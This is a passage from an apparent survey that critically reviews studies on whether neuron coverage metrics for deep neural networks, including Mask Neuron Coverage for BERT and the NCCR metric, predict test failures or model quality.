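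In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) replicated this work and also found that training on gradient attacks did not repair the failures found by coverage-driven search. The failures remained even when they restricted the search to differentiable image changes, so the search's use of non-differentiable changes, which a gradient attack could not have produced, does not seem to fully explain the result.

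These results show that the methods expose different weaknesses, but not that coverage explains the difference. PGD adds faint noise to individual pixels, while DeepHunter can blur or rotate the whole picture. Random search with DeepHunter's changes might find the same failures. Huang and colleagues' comparison of random and targeted search comes closer to isolating the effect of guidance, because both searches used the same kinds of change. Targeted search found clearly more failing seeds on video but only slightly more on film reviews.

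The same applies to the claim that guided search finds more plausible failures. Plausibility depends mainly on which edits the tool is allowed to make, and an attack can use natural edits too, as TextFooler did under strict limits. To test whether coverage helps find failures in a film-review classifier, a tester could give random search, guided search and an attack the same edits, limits and number of model runs. The tester could then have readers check the labels and group the failures by cause.

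## Studies relating coverage to failures and model quality

Researchers have measured coverage and failures across dozens of test suites or models and calculated the correlation between them. A positive correlation could mean that tests which reach new internal behaviour are more likely to fail. It could also mean only that larger suites had both higher coverage and more failures.

### How suite size creates a correlation

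Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of inputs, and a coverage metric has 100 conditions. Each input has a 1% chance of meeting any given condition, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly.

| Inputs in the suite | Expected coverage | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 10 | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 20 | 10% |

Coverage and failures both rise with suite size, although an input that meets a new condition is no more likely to fail than any other. A researcher who pooled suites of all three sizes would therefore find a strong correlation between coverage and failures. Among suites of exactly 100 inputs, some would cover 58% of the conditions and others 68% by chance, but both groups would average 10 failures.

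Fixing the suite size removes this effect, but it also makes even a real relationship hard to detect, because random suites of the same size from one test set tend to have similar coverage.

### Faults in suites of equal size

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared test suites of the same size. For each of six combinations of an image classifier and a dataset, they drew 60 random suites of unaltered images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. Within each size, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the suites in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

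Many misclassified images may share a cause, so the researchers tried to count faults instead of errors. They ran each misclassified image through VGG16, added its correct and predicted labels to the resulting features, and grouped similar images into clusters. They counted each cluster as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per classifier.

To check the clusters, they took each of the ten largest in turn and retrained two classifiers on 85% of its images. On average, the retrained classifiers correctly labelled 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that cluster, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The clusters therefore seem to reflect partly separate causes.

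Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared seven coverage metrics with two measures of input diversity that don't use the classifier at all. The more successful one, geometric diversity, puts the VGG16 features of the images into a matrix $V$, with one row per image, and calculates

$$
G = \det(V V^\top)
$$

This is the squared volume that the feature vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, it equals $1 - c^2$. Two images with identical features score 0, and two with unrelated features ($c = 0$) score 1.

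| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-ratio version | 0 |

Of the 210 correlations for the coverage metrics, 18 were positive and significant. Chance alone would produce about five, so there may be some relationship, but no metric showed it consistently.

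The evidence for geometric diversity is weaker than the 30 out of 30 result implies, because VGG16 features define both the diversity score and the faults. A suite that spreads widely over those features is therefore likely to reach more fault clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for a related problem by clustering all the test images, including those classified correctly. On two classifiers, suites that reached more of these clusters did not contain significantly more faults. Defining the faults with features from a different network would be a more direct check. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the plain misclassification rate.

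The correlations for geometric diversity also vary surprisingly little. In 20 settings on four of the classifiers, they range from 0.25 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. With 60 suites per setting, sampling error alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.12. The reason for the difference is unclear, and the result needs independent replication.

### Natural and adversarial inputs in the same suite

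Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that earlier studies found a positive correlation between coverage and misclassified inputs when the suites contained adversarial inputs, but no significant correlation when all the inputs were natural. The share of adversarial inputs can confound this correlation, as suite size can. A suite with more adversarial inputs has more failures by construction, and it also has higher coverage because perturbation raises coverage whether or not the label changes.

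*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short paper based on a preliminary exploration, adds that natural samples are very sparse in the finely divided space that coverage metrics define. If so, only artificial inputs may be able to meet most of the conditions that a natural test suite leaves unmet. Aiming for a high coverage score would then push testers away from the inputs that users submit.

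### Coverage across 100 models

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared models instead of test suites. They trained 25 image classifiers on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, then retrained each one three times, adding adversarial images from a different attack each time, for a total of 100 models. They measured each model's coverage with the original test set of its dataset, so suite size was the same for all models trained on the same dataset.

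Their main outcome was the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an input can move before its label could change. A higher score means a more robust model. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

The correlation between neuron coverage and CLEVER scores was between −0.16 and −0.29. A correlation of −0.29 means that the model with higher coverage was less robust in about 64% of pairs. Strong-activation coverage had a weak positive correlation on CIFAR-10, and no other metric had a positive correlation on either dataset.

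This correlation provides little evidence about whether a higher-coverage test suite would find more failures in a given model, which is often what a tester wants to know. Every model ran the same images, so the differences in coverage came from the models. A network in which those images activate fewer neurons has lower coverage, even though it was tested just as much.

Dong and colleagues also compared each retrained model's change in robustness with the coverage that the adversarial images had added to the test set. They found no correlation, except a negative one for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. Suite size probably varied here, because they kept only the successful adversarial images and the attacks' success rates ranged from 25% to 94%. Results also differed between types of network, and the GoogLeNet models often showed the opposite pattern to the others.

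They suggest that the metrics may be so easy to satisfy that they cannot distinguish robust models from fragile ones. They also point out that retraining differs from fixing a bug in a program, since a retrained network can behave like a new model. They describe both explanations as tentative.

### Retraining on images that raise coverage

Yan and colleagues, whose comparison of attacks with coverage-guided testing appeared in the previous section, also studied whether retraining image classifiers on images that raise coverage improves them. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment, using DeepHunter to find altered images that activated additional neurons. They added these images to the training set in stages and retrained the model each time. Like Yan and colleagues, they found that none of their measures of model quality rose steadily with coverage.

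The experiment did not control for the size of the training set, which grew at every stage. More data should normally help, so the lack of steady improvement is more notable. But a measure can dip once and still rise overall, so an unsteady trend is weaker evidence than a correlation near zero.

In their other, more informative comparison, Yang and colleagues retrained models on altered images that raised coverage and on images that left it unchanged, and tested the difference statistically. The images that raised coverage improved the models no more than the others did. This is evidence against using coverage to choose training data, but it doesn't settle whether coverage helps to choose tests, because an image can expose a failure without helping to repair it.

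### Mask Neuron Coverage

The most favourable evidence comes from text. In *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) used coverage to remove redundant CheckList tests for BERT and RoBERTa. Tests can be redundant because many sentences made from one template produce nearly the same response inside the model. In their example, "I liked this aircraft" adds nothing to a suite that already contains a similar sentence about the cabin crew.

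Their metric covers word neurons, which are the entries of the vector that each layer computes at each position in the text, and attention neurons, which are the weights that determine how much one position draws on another. The tester divides each neuron's range on the training data into sections, as in k-multisection coverage. The metric keeps every position separate, so it avoids the averaging over tokens that may have hidden errors in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

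For texts of up to 128 tokens, BERT has about 1.3 million word neurons and 2.4 million attention neurons. Many of these neurons respond to words that don't matter for the task, so the metric ignores unimportant words and word pairs. (Sekhon and colleagues report 0.1 million word neurons, which is the number in one layer.)

To find the important ones, Sekhon and colleagues insert an extra layer after the word vectors and train only that layer. It learns to drop words and pairs while keeping the model's predictions the same. If $W$ and $A$ are the numbers of word and attention sections that the tests reach through important words and pairs, and $W_{\text{all}}$ and $A_{\text{all}}$ are the total numbers of sections, the metric is

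$$
\mathrm{MNCover} = \frac{W + \lambda A}{W_{\text{all}} + \lambda A_{\text{all}}}
$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attention neurons.

For each type of change to the text, Sekhon and colleagues started with 1,500 tests and discarded any that did not increase coverage. Across both models, two datasets and 24 types of change, the filtered suites were 64% smaller on average and their failure detection was 13% better. The table gives some of the results for BERT, with and without the masks. Sekhon and colleagues report two failure rates for each filtered suite, and the table shows the lower one.

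| Change to the text | All tests | Filtered, no masks | Filtered, with masks | Tests removed, with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names changed | 5.1% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 63% |
| "Used to ..., but now" | 29.9% | 46.3% | 46.8% | 85% |
| Locations changed | 8.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 87% |
| Typing errors | 6.6% | 6.5% | 6.2% | 10% |

For names and changes of opinion over time, tests that added coverage failed much more often than the rest. For locations and typing errors, they failed slightly less often. The masks made almost no difference in these rows, so any benefit came from the simpler metric.

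Comparing failure rates avoids the effect of suite size but doesn't show how many failures the filter removed. For names, even if the filter had kept every failing test, removing 63% of the tests could have raised the failure rate only to 13.8%. The reported rate and the reported reduction therefore seem to describe different filtered suites. A useful control would be to filter the same tests by the similarity of their wording. If that worked equally well, testers would not need to look inside the model.

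### Covering the input space

Coverage can also be measured over inputs instead of neurons. Kim and colleagues describe one such metric, input distribution coverage, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa proposed in 2023. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each input into a few numbers and reconstruct it. The metric measures how many combinations of those numbers the tests include.

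Combinations of values are much harder to cover than individual values. Suppose the autoencoder describes each input with two numbers, and the tester divides the range of each into low, middle and high. Suppose also that there are three test inputs: one low on both numbers, one in the middle on both and one high on both. Together they cover all three ranges of each number but only three of the nine combinations. Neuron coverage misses combinations in the same way.

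According to Kim and colleagues, the metric correlates strongly with fault detection and complements metrics based on neurons. Together with the results for geometric diversity, this suggests that tests may be better chosen by describing the inputs than by describing the network's response to them. But the tester then depends on another network to describe the inputs well. For example, an autoencoder that ignored word order would miss the difference between reviews with and without a working negation.

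### When each class has its own neurons

Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, object to maximising neuron coverage. They ran 100 images of each digit through three small classifiers and recorded every neuron's output. The outputs were very similar for images of the same digit and clearly different across digits. They conclude that an input's class largely determines which neurons it should activate, so raising coverage blindly is unreasonable.

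This is a good argument against changing a single image to activate as many neurons as possible, as the attacks in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* did. It is a much weaker argument against measuring the coverage of a whole test suite, which can include ordinary images of all ten digits.

Pu and colleagues propose the neuron coverage change rate (NCCR), which measures how much selected neurons' outputs change when random noise is added to an input. On both digits and CIFAR-10, an ordinary model had a much higher rate than two models trained to resist attacks. Under a PGD attack, the ordinary models labelled no images correctly, while the two resistant digit models labelled about 94% correctly. Three models per dataset are too few to establish a correlation, but NCCR uses benign perturbed inputs more directly than coverage does, because it measures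 how much each input changes the network's internal values, whether or not an earlier test has already reached them.

### Coverage as a measure of variety

Supporters of coverage can accept most of these negative results if coverage is meant to make test suites varied, as Huang and colleagues hold, rather than to predict failures.

The evidence is mixed on the defence's claim that coverage rises with variety. Coverage usually rises when a suite includes more classes, as in the testRNN and transformer experiments. But Aghababaeyan and colleagues report no correlation between coverage and the diversity of natural inputs, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* concludes that many of the metrics are insensitive to functional diversity. These findings are compatible. Random suites of 100 or more images usually contain every class, so they differ mainly in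 finer ways, which the metrics may be too coarse to detect.

Variety also depends on how it is measured. Kim and colleagues note that two images can look alike to a person but produce very different neuron outputs. They applied a published clustering method to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found 40 clusters, so 40 images were enough for full diversity by that measure, though few testers would consider that a thorough test.

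A further problem is that a network can only respond to features it has learned. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high neuron coverage may simply mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If a sentiment classifier never saw sarcasm in training, it may have no neurons that respond specifically to sarcasm. A suite with no sarcastic reviews could then reach full coverage, and the score would not show that sarcasm was untested.

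Test suites that differ in a known way would give better evidence. Kim and colleagues propose building a sequence where each suite adds stronger tests to the previous one, then measuring how much each metric changes. They also recommend judging metrics by the faults that suites expose. These faults could be real mistakes by developers or planted ones, as in their experiment with deliberately damaged models.

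### Text and video

Almost all of this evidence concerns images. Dong, Yan, Yang, Aghababaeyan and their colleagues all used image classifiers, and Pu and colleagues added only speaker recognition. Sekhon and colleagues tested text but filtered test suites rather than correlating coverage with failures across many suites of equal size.

The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues, which covers 89 papers published up to April 2025, lists two relevant open problems: how structural coverage relates to the goals of testing, and whether methods work across tasks and models. For sequences, researchers have mainly tried the state-based metrics for recurrent networks and the later adaptations for transformers. For video classification, the main example is the UCF101 model in the testRNN experiments. None of this work includes a correlation study like the one on images.

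A film-review classifier would be a practical place to start. A tester could build two suites of 600 reviews from the same 500 ordinary ones, adding 100 more ordinary reviews to the first and 100 that contain negation, sarcasm or a change of opinion to the second. People would check every label, and both suites would have the same balance of positive and negative labels. If temporal coverage rose more, over many random draws, with the varied reviews, it would be measuring variety within a class. The tester could then select new reviews by coverage, by diversity of wording and at random, and compare how many distinct faults each selection exposed.
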